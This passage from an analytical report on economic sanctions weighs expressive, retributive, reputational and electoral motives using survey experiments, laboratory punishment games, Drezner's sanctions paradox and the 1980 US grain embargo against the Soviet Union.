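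The objection doesn't apply to retribution. Nossal calls retribution instrumental too, because it has a purpose, but that purpose is to make the wrongdoer suffer, which doesn't require anyone to act or think differently afterwards. Another scholar had suggested that American policy towards Cuba turned into punishment once it failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. Baldwin answered in his 1985 book *Economic Statecraft* that the sanctions also made Cuba's example less attractive, limited what Castro could do and imposed costs on the Soviet Union, and that pure sadism is rarely a goal of foreign policy. Even if all of that is true, American officials could still have wanted Castro to suffer for what he had done.

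Baldwin comes close to Nossal on one point, because he counts the costs that a sanction imposes on a defiant target as part of its success. He borrows an example from Thomas Schelling about a man who buys a bullet to use against an enemy. If the enemy has to buy an expensive bulletproof vest, the bullet was a good investment even though it killed nobody. For Baldwin, a target that refuses to comply but bears heavy costs as a result has given the sender part of what it wanted, whereas someone seeking retribution would say that the sender had got everything it wanted.

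The objection doesn't rule out a wish to avoid complicity either. A government may refuse to buy a regime's tobacco because it doesn't want to take part in a wrong, just as a person might refuse stolen goods even if the thief has other customers. This motive is close to the economists' idea of confirming one's identity. Unlike retribution, it doesn't require the target to suffer, but it does require the sender to stop its own trade. A government that condemned Rhodesia while letting its companies trade there through a neighbour would have failed by its own standard.

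### What could count against pure expression

The claim that a sanction was purely expressive is easier to disprove than to prove. One piece of evidence that the government planned for some other result is enough to disprove it. Proving it requires ruling out every other result the government might have wanted, including effects on voters and on countries not involved.

Plans and forecasts made before the decision are especially useful for judging whether sanctions were meant only to express condemnation. Levy's forecast for the oil embargo and Wilson's thinking about compliance count against a purely expressive reading of the Rhodesian sanctions. A forecast of failure would be weaker evidence for such a reading, since a government that doesn't expect the target to change may still hope to impress its neighbours.

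The terms for lifting sanctions can also help show whether a government wants only retribution. Such a government should stop when it thinks the offender has suffered enough, even if the offender is still defiant. A government that promises to lift sanctions in return for a concession wants the concession as well. This test works best when the offence is over, as with the Korean airliner. It is less useful when the offence is continuing, because ending the offence can satisfy both aims. When white-minority rule in Rhodesia ended in 1979, Britain had got what it demanded and no longer had an offence to condemn.

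A government that only wanted to announce its disapproval would have little reason to chase smugglers, since imposing the sanction already announces it. Effort spent on enforcement is therefore evidence against that motive, but not against retribution, because smuggling spares the offender some of the punishment. A sanction kept secret from everyone but the target couldn't be meant to signal to the world or win votes, though it could still be meant to punish the target or make it comply.

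Officials' statements are unreliable evidence of whether they wanted to punish. Nossal points out that leaders tend to leave anger out of their public statements and memoirs because they need to appear to be pursuing sensible goals. Scholars can add to the problem by devising clever explanations that credit officials with purposes nobody had at the time. But Nossal also quotes the sanctions scholar Margaret Doxey, who observed that policymakers often claim to have wanted punishment all along so that nobody can accuse them of failing to get compliance. A minister who first talks about compliance and later about punishment may therefore have had the same motive throughout.

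## How much citizens will pay for sanctions

A leader can win votes with a costly sanction only if voters tolerate the cost, and a public that wants to condemn an offence must want it enough to give something up. Ordinary opinion polls are a poor guide to this willingness. In a May 2022 Monmouth University poll, 77 percent of Americans supported sanctions, according to an article on E-IR, a website about international relations. But the article notes that most surveys mention costs only after people have said whether they support the policy. People who have just backed sanctions may not want to reverse themselves, so these polls may exaggerate how much cost people will tolerate.

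Experiments avoid this problem by telling randomly assigned groups about different costs from the start. If support differs between the groups by more than chance would produce, the cost is the reason. Some experiments measure support on a scale, and others measure how much money people would pay.

### What Americans want sanctions to achieve

For *Sanction Consequences and Citizen Support* (2017), Heinrich, Kobayashi and Peterson recruited 1,738 Americans in January 2015 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read three invented cases in which a foreign country had either cracked down on a minority or invaded a neighbour, and the American government proposed sanctions. The researchers randomly varied how many American jobs the sanctions would destroy, from 100 to 55,000. They also varied the harm to the target's economy, the progress towards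 stopping the offence, and the chance of deterring the target from offending again. Some versions added that the sanctions could discourage other countries from similar offences. Participants rated each proposal on a 9-point scale.

Raising the job losses from 100 to 10,000 lowered support by about 0.9 points. The statistical model assumes that every tenfold increase does the same damage, which makes it about 0.45 points each time. On that assumption, one can work out how far job losses would have to rise from 100 to cancel each of the benefits:

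| Benefit in the description | Gain in support | Job losses that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Will probably or certainly deter the target in future, instead of "not likely" | 1.2 | 46,000 |
| "Meaningful" progress towards stopping the offence, instead of "imperceptible" | 0.6 | 2,200 |
| "Severe" harm to the target's economy, instead of "imperceptible" | 0.5 at most | 1,300 |
| Could deter other countries | 0.33 | 540 |

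People cared most about whether the target would behave better in future. It made little difference whether the offence was a crackdown or an invasion, although the researchers had expected invasions to attract more support.

The ranking of the benefits partly reflects how they were worded. The best long-run outcome was that sanctions would "certainly" deter the target, while the best short-run outcome was only "meaningful" progress. Participants read only that other countries "could" be deterred. Heinrich and colleagues did not promise complete success in the short run because they thought it unrealistic, and they warn against comparing the two effects closely.

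The job losses were also small. Ten thousand jobs was less than one in 10,000 American jobs, and few participants can have expected to lose their own. The experiment therefore shows how people weigh a small national loss, but gives little evidence of what they would give up themselves.

### What Germans would add to their energy bills

In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, 2,007 German citizens took part in a survey about sanctions on Russia. Energy prices were uncertain at the time. Each respondent saw six packages of sanctions and named the largest monthly rise in their household's energy costs, up to €150, that they would accept for each. The average was just over €30, about a tenth of the energy costs they reported.

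Respondents would pay a little over €6 more for a package that cut Russian oil imports by 90 percent than for one that cut them by 10 percent. The average was €30, so they would pay roughly €27 for the small cut and €33 for one nine times as large. People paying mainly for results should have shown a larger gap between the two amounts. Most of the €30 seems to have been for doing something about Russia at all, which fits the expressive motive. But the same answers could also come from people who had no firm figure in mind, picked one that sounded reasonable and adjusted it slightly for each package.

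The German survey may also help resolve a disagreement about harm to the target. Heinrich and colleagues found that more harm raised support, whereas McLean and Roblyer's *Public support for economic sanctions* (2017) found that support fell when the target's population suffered a great deal. In Germany, the effect depended on whether the package also seized the assets of Russian oligarchs, which by itself added €4.74 to what respondents would pay. They would pay €1.48 more for sanctions that raised unemployment in Russia if the package included the seizure and €0.80 less if it didn't, though the statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak.

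One explanation is that Germans think only the elite can change an autocracy's policy, so hurting ordinary Russians is pointless unless the elite is under pressure too. Another is that they think it unfair to punish ordinary people while the main culprits escape. The first reason is instrumental and the second retributive, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

### What people think sanctions cost

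Voters react to the cost they expect, which can be far from the actual cost. Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko (2026), in *Enhancing public support for international sanctions*, surveyed 1,152 people in Germany and 1,117 in Poland in April and May 2022. They asked how much of its GDP each country would lose in a year from a full embargo on Russian oil, gas and coal. The average guess was 14.2 percent in Germany and 12.2 percent in Poland. The researchers counted anything above 3 percent in Germany and 1 percent in Poland as an overestimate.

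Randomly chosen participants then learned the experts' estimate. Their agreement that the embargo would cost too much fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points on a 7-point scale, and their support for the embargo rose by about 0.4 points. Comparing the loss with the damage from Covid-19, or with Russia's own expected loss, had no further effect.

Many participants probably had no real idea of the cost. Germans guessed 9.6 percent on average if they had first seen recent growth figures, and 18.7 percent if they had not. Support among Germans who received no correction was around the middle of the scale, and more of them would surely have opposed the embargo if they had truly expected to lose a seventh of the national income. A government that corrects such guesses may therefore gain less support than the size of the error suggests.

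Even the correct figure, 3 percent of GDP, was far more than Germans said they would pay. It was then about €110 billion, or roughly €2,600 for each of the country's 41.6 million households. Respondents to the July survey were willing to pay an average of €30 a month, or €360 a year. The comparison is rough, because companies and the government would absorb part of the loss and the €360 covers only energy bills, but these differences probably don't account for a sevenfold gap. A German government that imposed a full embargo would have had to hide the cost, spread it over many years or persuade people to pay much more.

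National averages also hide divisions that matter to a leader, who gains little from a favourable average if their own supporters dislike the sanctions. *Demand-side constraints on European solidarity for energy sanctions* (Oana, Moise and Truchlewski, 2025) reports an experiment in seven EU countries that varied several features of a described policy at once. It found wide agreement on energy sanctions between the countries, apart from Hungary, but more potential for conflict within each country, along lines of identity, party and economic interest.

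Support may also depend on what people think others want. Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko describe an earlier study of a German energy embargo that tested several arguments on the public. Only the argument that most citizens already favoured the embargo raised support.

### Moral duty and the wish to have an effect

More than 1,000 companies left Russia in the months after the invasion, many going further than their governments required. *Private sanctions* (Hart, Thesmar and Zingales, 2024) examines how much ordinary people would pay to punish a company that stayed. In May 2022, the researchers asked 2,915 Americans to imagine being an employee, a customer or a shareholder of such a company. Participants could resign, buy their petrol elsewhere or sell their shares, at a randomly chosen personal cost of nothing, $100 or $500.

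The researchers model the decision with four quantities. With the symbols simplified, a person acts if

M + H + E > cost

M is the value of doing the right thing regardless of the consequences. H is the satisfaction of hurting the company. E is the good the person expects the protest to do, which depends on the chance that the protest makes the company leave, the chance that its leaving weakens the Russian government, how much better the world would then be, and how much the person cares about other people. Random variation around this sum explains why similar people choose differently.

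To isolate M, the researchers told some participants that their action would not affect the company. The petrol station, for example, would immediately find another customer. H and E are then zero, so only the moral motive can outweigh the cost. Among these 1,285 participants, the model's log-odds of acting were 0.51 when acting was free and fell by 0.2 for every $100 of cost. The odds are even when 0.51 − 0.2 × (cost ÷ $100) = 0, which gives an estimated value of about $250 for the average participant's moral motive.

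Other participants learned that their action would hurt the company. This made no clear difference to customers or employees, but shareholders were more likely to sell if selling would lower the share price. A 5 percent fall in the price was worth about $305 to them. Hart and colleagues describe this as similar in size to the average moral motive, but shareholders had a weaker moral motive than the other groups. The same calculation for shareholders alone gives about $125, so the effect on the company was worth more than twice as much to them as acting on principle.

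The $305 combines H and E, and the experiment can't separate the wish to hurt the company from the hope of ending the war. Hart and colleagues say that the $250 could include a wish to look virtuous, to oneself or to others, as well as pure principle. Some participants may also have ignored the statement that their action would have no effect.

Participants who thought companies should leave Russia whatever the consequences also tended to think that leaving would help end the war. When asked directly, 61 percent agreed that doing business in Russia was like being an accomplice to the war, and 45 percent thought a company's departure could encourage the Kremlin to stop it. The 61 percent figure suggests that many people want to avoid complicity, one of the few purely expressive motives that Baldwin's objection does not rule out.

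Across the whole survey, 66 percent of respondents would act if it cost nothing, 53 percent if it cost $100 and 43 percent if it cost $500. Hart and colleagues use these shares to calculate an average willingness to pay of $252. They count the 43 percent as willing to pay exactly $500, though some would presumably pay more. If that group would pay $1,000 on average, the overall average would rise to about $470. The cost at which support drops below half depends less on such guesses. Interpolating between $100 and $500 puts it at about $220.

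The invented sanction at the start of this report cost each American about $30 a year. Most of these participants would apparently pay that, or even several times as much. But the expensive embargoes that are hardest to explain could easily cost more than $220 per person, and a leader who imposed one would then be asking most people to pay more than they say it is worth to them.

### When the price goes up

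The political scientist Paul Musgrave has studied how much citizens will pay for sanctions using contingent valuation, in which researchers offer people a policy at a stated price and vary the price to see how many still accept it. His research includes a 2026 survey on successful sanctions against Russia, a 2022 experiment on how much success matters, and an experiment about a crisis over Taiwan. People would pay substantially more when sanctions were more likely to succeed, and support fell substantially as the expected cost rose.

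In the 2022 experiment, participants also explained their answers in their own words, and moral arguments became less common as the cost increased. The same pattern would appear if everyone's moral motive stayed the same, so it does not show that moral feeling weakens as the cost rises. Suppose every participant values condemning the offence at $250. They would accept a price of $50 and explain that the offence was wrong, but refuse a price of $500 and explain that it costs too much, even though they still value condemning the offence at $250.

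Citizens may condemn an offence for its own sake and still refuse to pay more than a certain amount to do so. This expressive motive cannot as easily explain why they care whether sanctions succeed. Someone who wanted only to condemn an invasion would have no reason to pay more for sanctions that were likely to work.

The Taiwan experiment found the least public support for costly sanctions. Musgrave found that Americans would not accept any kind of economic cost for sanctioning China, which matters for whether the United States could punish China for breaking an agreement on AI. Americans may expect sanctions on China to hurt them more than sanctions on Russia, because they buy far more from China. They may also doubt that China would give in. Or a hypothetical crisis may not arouse the anger that a real invasion would, and willingness to pay could rise once people saw pictures of one. Researchers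 have registered a plan for another experiment, *US Public and Economic Coercion* (2026), to measure what Americans would pay to coerce China and Canada. It should help show how much willingness to pay depends on whether the target is a rival or an ally.

### Paying to punish someone who never finds out

Retribution and deterrence are hard to separate in surveys because almost any punishment can serve both. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated them in a Zurich laboratory by letting people punish offenders in secret.

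Their game had three players: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander each received 5 Swiss francs and could entrust the money to the trustee, in whose hands it grew to between two and six times the original amount. The trustee could return half, a quarter or none of a player's enlarged sum. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings, by 20 centimes for every 10 spent. In some rounds the trustee would learn of the punishment, but in others the trustee lost the money without finding out why, because the final payment could have come about in many ways.

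The 111 men who played the punisher spent more on secretly punishing trustees who returned nothing than on punishing those who had been fair, even though trustees can't learn anything from a secret punishment. They also punished less when a computer had chosen the unfair amount, so envy of a richer player doesn't fully explain their behaviour. These results are strong evidence that people will pay for retribution alone.

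Punishers still punished more often, and spent more, when the trustee would find out. Crockett and colleagues interpret this mainly as a wish to tell the trustee that they had broken a norm, but acknowledge that some punishers may have wanted the trustee to feel bad as well as lose money. If so, the secret rounds understate how much of the punishment was retribution.

Sanctions usually punish a wrong done to someone else, such as Ukrainians or a persecuted minority. The most similar rounds in the experiment were those in which the trustee had cheated the bystander. Punishers punished less in secret in those rounds than when the trustee had cheated them, and the evidence that they spent more on unfair trustees than on fair ones was only borderline. Retribution is therefore a more plausible motive for a country that has lost its own citizens, as with the Korean airliner, than for one outraged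 on another country's behalf.

The sums were small, the punishers were men with an average age of 23, and each could see exactly who had cheated whom. A voter deciding about sanctions knows much less about who is responsible. Asked afterwards about their reasons, the punishers rated deterrence at 3.06 on average on a 5-point scale and retribution at only 1.75. Their ratings for deterrence matched their behaviour reasonably well, but their ratings for retribution were unrelated to how much they had spent on secret punishment. Surveys may therefore miss a wish for revenge, because people may not recognise it or may prefer not to admit it.

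### Whether people would really pay

Participants could say they would pay $500 without paying anything, so Hart and colleagues tested their sincerity by letting them give 50 cents of their $3 payment to a Ukrainian relief fund. Eighteen percent did. Of these donors, 68 percent had said they would act against the company, compared with 51 percent of the rest. These figures imply that fewer than a quarter of the people who said they would act donated.

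Some of the others may have distrusted the charity or given elsewhere. To address this, Hart and colleagues repeated the analysis on only those people who either refused to act or said they would act and then donated. Cost mattered about as much in this group, and compassionate and older people were again more willing to act. This supports the pattern of the results but not the $250 estimate, because the test excludes most of the people who claimed they would pay. Only about a fifth of those left were willing to act, compared with 54 percent of the full sample.

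The researchers have other reasons to trust the answers. Participants responded to the price, and people who only wanted to look good would have had less reason to do so. The average is also close to the €269 per household implied by a separate German survey about a fuel surcharge. But two hypothetical surveys can share the same bias, and Hart and colleagues accept that theirs probably overstates the dollar value of moral motives.

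Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko also measured behaviour. Participants could volunteer for up to three pages of a dull task, finding particular numbers among 40. For each page they completed with at least 90 percent accuracy, the researchers donated €0.20 to organisations campaigning against Russian fuel imports. Learning the true cost of the embargo had raised people's stated support for it, but it didn't make them any more likely to volunteer or to do the task well.

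Many people did some work for the cause, but the information did not change how many did. The German participants completed 1,551 pages at 20 cents each, about 45 percent of the maximum, and earned €310.20 for the campaigners. The task is also an odd test of the information, because learning that an embargo is cheaper than they feared gives people a reason to accept it but little new reason to search for numbers on behalf of a campaign group.

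Private willingness to pay could understate support for government sanctions. A person who boycotts a petrol station makes the sacrifice alone, whereas a law requires it of everyone, so the same personal sacrifice achieves much more. Hart and colleagues use this point to explain why the United States sent Ukraine $48 billion of aid in 2022, when their survey implied a total willingness to pay of only about $31 billion.

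Governments also don't ask voters before imposing the cost of sanctions. Voters get a higher energy bill months later and decide whether to blame the leader, the target or the energy company. Leaders therefore risk resentment over the cost more than a refusal to pay it. The small or missing gains in presidents' approval suggest that even people who accept the cost seldom reward the leader who imposed it.

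### Voters who want deterrence

Heinrich and colleagues think their findings help explain why governments keep using sanctions that win no concessions. If citizens care most about preventing the next offence, a sanction that fails to reverse the present one can still satisfy them. Walter's surveys also suggest this, since a warning about encouraging further offences cancelled the effect of the costs.

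This makes the home-voter and reputation motives harder to separate. A leader who cares only about votes may impose a costly sanction because voters want to deter future offenders. But voters seem to care more about deterring the country that has already offended than about deterring others. A reputation that impresses ten other governments could therefore benefit the country far more than it helps its leader at the next election, although that conclusion is uncertain because the experiment used weaker wording about other countries.

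Unlike real voters, the participants were also told how likely deterrence was. Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment shows only that citizens would like sanctions to deter, and does not test whether they do. Uncertainty about deterrence can help a leader. Anyone can see within months that the target has not withdrawn its troops, but nobody can show that it would have invaded another country without the sanctions. A leader who promised a withdrawal that doesn't come can therefore switch to talking about deterrence.

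Voters may not accept the switch, because news of failure reduces their support, as the experiment in *How Citizens Update their Preferences on Foreign Policy* showed. A leader who only needs voters to believe in deterrence can stop once they do, but one who wants actual deterrence has to convince foreign governments, which may watch how strictly the sender enforces the sanctions long after its own public has lost interest.

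## How to tell the motives apart

A leader who keeps enforcing a sanction after voters have stopped paying attention probably wants something besides their approval. Other clues are how much the sanction costs, how publicly the government acts, when it acts, whom it punishes and when it stops. But one sanction can serve several motives. A president may use the same embargo to punish an invasion, warn other governments and please voters. The table shows, for each motive, what a government would do if that were its only one.

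| Clue | Reputation | Home-voter | Legislative | Expressive | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender cost | High enough to put off a sender that is bluffing | Low, or hidden from voters | Low for influential groups | No more than the condemnation is worth | High for firms that sell the goods |
| Publicity | Visible to other possible offenders | Loud at home | Votes and speeches in the legislature | Loud, though retribution can be secret | Unnecessary |
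| Timing | After the target defies a threat | While voters are angry, or before an election | After a vote or a legal trigger | Soon after the offence | Before the target gets the goods, even without an offence |
| Choice of target | Any offender whose punishment others will notice | Countries that voters dislike | Countries with few friends in the legislature | The worst offenders, including allies | Countries that could use the goods dangerously |
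| Enforcement | Strict and visible | Weaker once the press loses interest | As strict as the legislature can check | Strict for retribution, lax for a mere announcement | Strict, especially against smuggling |
| Lifting | After the target gives way | When the sanction becomes unpopular | When the law or the lobbying changes | When the offence ends or the offender has suffered enough | When the goods no longer matter |

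Evidence helps to tell the motives apart only if they would lead a government to act differently. A quick response to an offence reveals little, because most of the motives would produce one. Publicity is also weak evidence, because governments quarrel more openly with adversaries than with allies, whatever their motive. In the mid-1970s the United States put economic pressure on South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and told the public only afterwards. When North Korea tried to acquire nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, American officials discussed sanctions openly at the United Nations.

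A more informative test is whether the sender first gives the target a private chance to yield. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage, before sanctions are imposed, and supports this with data on disputes over economic and regulatory policy. A leader who wants a concession should welcome a private threat that works, while one who wants to look tough in public gains nothing from it.

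Favouritism is also useful evidence of other motives, because a government that cared only about condemning bad conduct would treat countries with similar records the same way. In the 1990s American law required the president to certify each year which countries were helping to fight the drug trade, and threatened the others with sanctions. The Clinton administration certified Mexico but not Colombia, although their records were much alike. Clinton later admitted that automatic sanctions put "enormous pressure" on officials to fudge the facts.

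### Expecting more trouble from the same country

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) compares several of these explanations directly. In Drezner's own theory, the sender and the target are both thinking about their next dispute. A target that concedes gives the sender leverage and a reputation for toughness, which the sender can use against it later. Adversaries who expect to clash again care a great deal about this, while allies care more about the sanction's immediate cost to them.

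In the theory, roughly, the sender imposes a sanction if k × T is greater than S, where T is the target's loss, S is the sender's own loss, and k is how much the sender values weakening the target. Suppose k is 0.2 for an ally and 0.8 for an adversary, and either would lose 10 from the sanction. The sender would then accept a loss of up to 2 to punish the ally and up to 8 to punish the adversary. But the adversary is also less willing to give in, because it expects the sender to exploit any concession. Governments will therefore accept the largest losses when sanctions win the fewest concessions, even if no voter or legislator is pushing them.

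Drezner opens with two contrasting examples. The United Nations embargo of 1990 cost Iraq about half its national product, but Iraq would not leave Kuwait. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a close ally. The following year a new Israeli government agreed to stop building new settlements in the occupied territories.

*Statistical tests* (Drezner 1999) compares the explanations using the database of Hufbauer and colleagues, which then held 116 cases. Drezner predicted from the domestic-politics explanation that democracies would impose sanctions more often, and that senders would use them more against distant countries, where military force is harder to use. He predicted from the signalling explanation that targets would concede more when the sanctions cost the sender more, when other countries joined in, or when the sender also threatened force.

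The domestic-politics explanation failed to predict when senders started sanctions, but it was somewhat better at predicting the results. Signalling could not explain how much targets conceded. The expectation of future conflict did better than either explanation. *Plausibility probes* (Drezner 1999) reviews older statistical studies that also rejected domestic pressure as the cause of sanctions.

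This is good evidence that hostility between two countries matters, but weaker evidence against the home-voter motive, because whether a country is a democracy is a crude measure of what its leader wants from voters. American presidents face angry voters in some months and indifferent ones in others, though the country remains a democracy. The result is also disputed. Lektzian analysed all sanctions from 1950 to 1989 and found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to use them, though less likely to use them on each other.

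The test of signalling is also weak evidence about the reputation motive, because it measures what the present target concedes, not whether the sanction deters later offenders. Reputation is also part of Drezner's theory, so the theory's success can't show whether senders wanted to look tough or to weaken a rival. The best clue is that Drezner's senders were reluctant to punish allies, which suggests they were thinking mainly about the present target. A sender that wanted to impress the whole world would have good reason to punish an ally now and then, since punishing a friend is harder and so more convincing.

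The data also have limits. Most of the cases come from the Cold War, and Drezner had to infer what governments expected from their alliances and rivalries. Hufbauer and colleagues admit that they probably missed sanctions that major powers imposed quietly for modest aims. If quiet sanctions mostly target allies, as Drezner's case studies suggest, the database understates how often governments sanction their allies.

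Russia's sanctions after the Soviet Union broke up provide a separate test of the theory, because Russia made similar demands of fourteen new neighbours. In the 1990s it put economic pressure on unfriendly neighbours more often and at greater cost to itself, but friendly ones conceded more. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, repeated the test for the 2000s. Russia still used sanctions heavily, but they worked much less well, and the theory's predictions were less accurate. Hillebrand and Bervoets suggest that Russia's neighbours had responded to its early successes by finding other trading partners and energy suppliers.

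### Why governments join each other's sanctions

Senders often spend months persuading other countries to join their sanctions. They may do so because voters like to see allies agree, or because a sanction does more damage when the target can't buy elsewhere. Walentek's *Instrumental or Symbolic?* compares these explanations.

The instrumental explanation has to solve a problem, since each country would rather let the others stop trading while it carries on. Suppose each of two countries loses 3 by joining a sanction and gains 4 if the other joins. Both gain 1 if both join, but a country that keeps trading while its partner joins gains the full 4. If they deal with each other only once, neither will join. If they expect to meet again, a country that cheats gets 4 once and then loses its partner's help. With c as the cost of joining, b as the benefit from the partner's joining and w as the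 chance of another round, cooperation pays if

w ≥ c / b

Here the chance of another round, w, has to be at least 75 percent. If the cost of joining rises from 3 to 3.8, w has to be at least 95 percent, so partners are harder to keep when sanctions hurt them more. The same condition applies to reputation, except that w is replaced by the chance that a potential partner knows how the country behaved in the past.

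Walentek tested this on 145 cases in which a country threatened sanctions through an international organisation, 102 of which involved joint sanctions or threats. Each extra year that the leading sender had belonged to the organisation raised the odds of joint action by about 4 percent, or 50 percent over ten years. The odds of joint action were about four times as high for senders that had been strongly committed to their previous sanctions as for weakly committed ones.

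The result for membership is less convincing than the one for commitment. A country's length of membership increases each year, and joint sanctions were becoming more common anyway. Walentek's analysis doesn't adjust for the year, so some of the apparent effect of long membership may be due to this general trend.

The paper also examines whether joint sanctions please voters more. It follows the approval of American presidents for three months after they threatened or imposed sanctions between 1948 and 1999. The simplest version of the analysis implies these average changes, in percentage points:

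| | Threat only | Sanctions imposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| With other countries | −0.1 | −0.8 |

When the United States acted alone, presidents who imposed sanctions did about 2 points better than those who only threatened them. Having partners did not increase this advantage and may have eliminated it, though the data include only ten months with a joint threat that the president never carried out. Leaders therefore seem to have sought partners for some reason other than votes. That doesn't tell us why they wanted sanctions, because a president could impose them to please voters and then recruit allies to make them work.

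Voters may have been punishing retreat rather than rewarding sanctions, because the 2 points are measured against presidents who dropped a threat. Walentek later found neither a reward nor a punishment.

When a sender wants other states to join its sanctions, its reputation with those states matters too. The political scientist Lisa Martin, whose argument Drezner summarises, thinks that a great power can persuade others to join by accepting high costs itself, which shows them that it is serious. A sender may therefore choose an expensive sanction to convince its friends, whatever the target thinks of it.

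### The grain embargo of 1980

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of 1979. On 4 January 1980 President Carter announced on television that the United States would withhold 17 million tonnes of grain that the Soviet Union had expected to buy, mainly as animal feed. He also restricted sales of advanced technology and later led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Few people wanted a war over Afghanistan, so Baldwin's method of comparing an embargo with the alternatives leaves a choice between measures like these and a protest.

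A wish for votes does not easily explain the cost to farmers. Carter had campaigned against grain embargoes in 1976, and his vice president, Walter Mondale, argued against this one. If Carter had only wanted to look tough, he could have limited the sanctions to technology and the Olympics, which mattered far less to farmers. That choice would also have fitted Attia's finding that presidents in trouble at home choose sanctions that do little harm there.

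Congress can't explain farmers' losses from the grain embargo either, since no law required the embargo and Carter used powers he already had. Denial explains the limits on technology better than the embargo on grain, because animal feed has little military use. Reputation does explain the losses, because a president who angers farmers in an election year shows that he is willing to accept political harm for his policy. Retribution would explain them too if the Soviet Union was most vulnerable on grain, but the losses would then have been only an unwelcome side effect.

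Carter tried to limit farmers' losses by promising that the government would buy grain and support prices, which moved part of the burden to taxpayers. Voters at home clearly influenced how he designed the embargo, even if they were not the reason for it. He also let the Soviet Union buy another 8 million tonnes, because the United States had promised to sell them under an existing agreement. Keeping that promise reduced the pressure on Moscow, but a sender that wants to look tough may also want to look like a reliable supplier.

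Carter announced the embargo 17 days before the Iowa caucuses, the first contest for the presidential nominations, which suggests an electoral motive. Most Americans supported the embargo at first, and Carter beat his Democratic challenger, Edward Kennedy, by almost two to one in a state full of grain farmers. But the Soviet Union had chosen the date of the invasion, and Carter's approval had already jumped after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in November. Kennedy opposed the embargo to try to win over farmers. Carter may have thought that voters would admire a president who put the country before Iowa, but a candidate who cared only about winning would probably not have risked angering Iowa's farmers.

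Carter's stated reasons fit several motives. He warned that aggression becomes "a contagious disease" if nobody opposes it, an argument for deterring others. He said that the United States could not carry on business as usual, which sounds like a wish to avoid complicity. Later in January he told Congress that the Soviet Union must pay "a concrete price", which could mean either retribution or deterrence. He did not mention votes, but he would not be expected to even if they had influenced him.

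The Carter administration's actions are more helpful. It asked other grain exporters not to replace the missing American grain. Several agreed to hold back, but Argentina refused and greatly increased its sales to the Soviet Union. Carter would not have needed to ask this if he had wanted only to announce his disapproval. The request fits both reputation and retribution as motives, since Argentine grain made the embargo look weak and spared the Soviet Union much of the punishment.

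Ronald Reagan promised during the 1980 campaign to end the embargo, and did so on 24 April 1981, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan. He said it had been ineffective and had unfairly singled out farmers, and that he had waited until the Soviet Union could not mistake the decision for weakness. Farmers' votes are the most obvious reason for ending the embargo, but concern for reputation seems to have delayed the end by about three months.

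The reversal is hard for Drezner's theory to explain, because Reagan expected at least as much conflict with Moscow as Carter had, so k in the rule above had not fallen. But once the Soviet Union was buying elsewhere, the embargo may have hurt it so little that even a hostile president had little reason to impose losses on farmers. The two explanations are hard to separate because farmers had made the same complaint.

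In August 1983 the Reagan administration signed a new long-term grain agreement with the Soviet Union. A week later a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Reagan called it a massacre but let the grain sales continue. Anger may have been one reason for the 1980 embargo, but in 1983 it was not enough to make a president oppose the farmers again. A mixture of deterrence and retribution therefore best explains why the 1980 embargo began, while farmers' votes and the Soviet Union's success in finding other suppliers best explain why it ended.

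### Public threats that are hard to drop

As James Fearon argued in 1994, voters can also help a leader convince foreign governments, because audience costs make a public threat more believable.

In the opening example, imposing the sanction was worth −5.8 to the leader and doing nothing was worth zero, so a private threat would have been a bluff. If the leader makes the threat in public and would lose 7 by dropping it, imposing the sanction becomes the better choice. The target may then give in before anybody has lost any trade. But if the leader would lose only 4 by dropping the threat, the leader will still drop it. A threat of very expensive sanctions is therefore believable only if audience costs are large.

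The best evidence that audience costs exist comes from survey experiments. In 2007 Michael Tomz reported that Americans who read about an invented crisis disapproved more of a president who threatened force and backed down than of one who stayed out. Historians and political scientists have had more trouble finding the effect in real crises. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it is consistent. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in 2012 and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them.

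All of this work is about military threats. On sanctions, Walentek at first reported that approval fell by 3.9 to 4.7 points after presidents threatened to impose them alone and then did not. Those figures are hard to trust because they are the constant terms of two statistical models, so they also depend on which president and which year of the term the models use as a baseline. Without adjustments for president and year of term, the fall was only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

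Audience costs probably exist, but they look too small to make a president impose a sanction that would badly hurt the economy. They may be larger than they appear in the historical record. The leaders who would suffer most from backing down have the most reason not to bluff, so scholars will rarely see them back down.

### What a popular sanction reveals

Voters who demand a sanction make it more likely, but they also make it less informative. Suppose a foreign government thinks a sender is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. Resolute senders impose sanctions after 90 percent of offences and irresolute ones after 30 percent. If this sender imposes a sanction, the chance that it is resolute becomes

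(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Suppose that voters are furious about the offence, so that even irresolute leaders impose sanctions 80 percent of the time. The same calculation then gives only a 53 percent chance that the leader is resolute. The foreign government has learned almost nothing, because nearly any leader would have imposed sanctions.

| How often irresolute senders impose sanctions | Belief in resolve after a sanction | Belief in resolve after no sanction |
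|---|---|---|
| 10% (voters would punish the leader for it) | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 80% (voters demand it) | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

A sanction that barely hurts the sender reveals as little about its resolve as a very popular one does. Whang and Kim (2015), in *International Signaling and Economic Sanctions*, fitted a model of this kind to data on real disputes. They found that most sanctions hurt the sender too little for targets to tell a resolute sender from a bluffing one. Targets rarely changed their minds about a sender's resolve after sanctions, but did so much more often after a military challenge.

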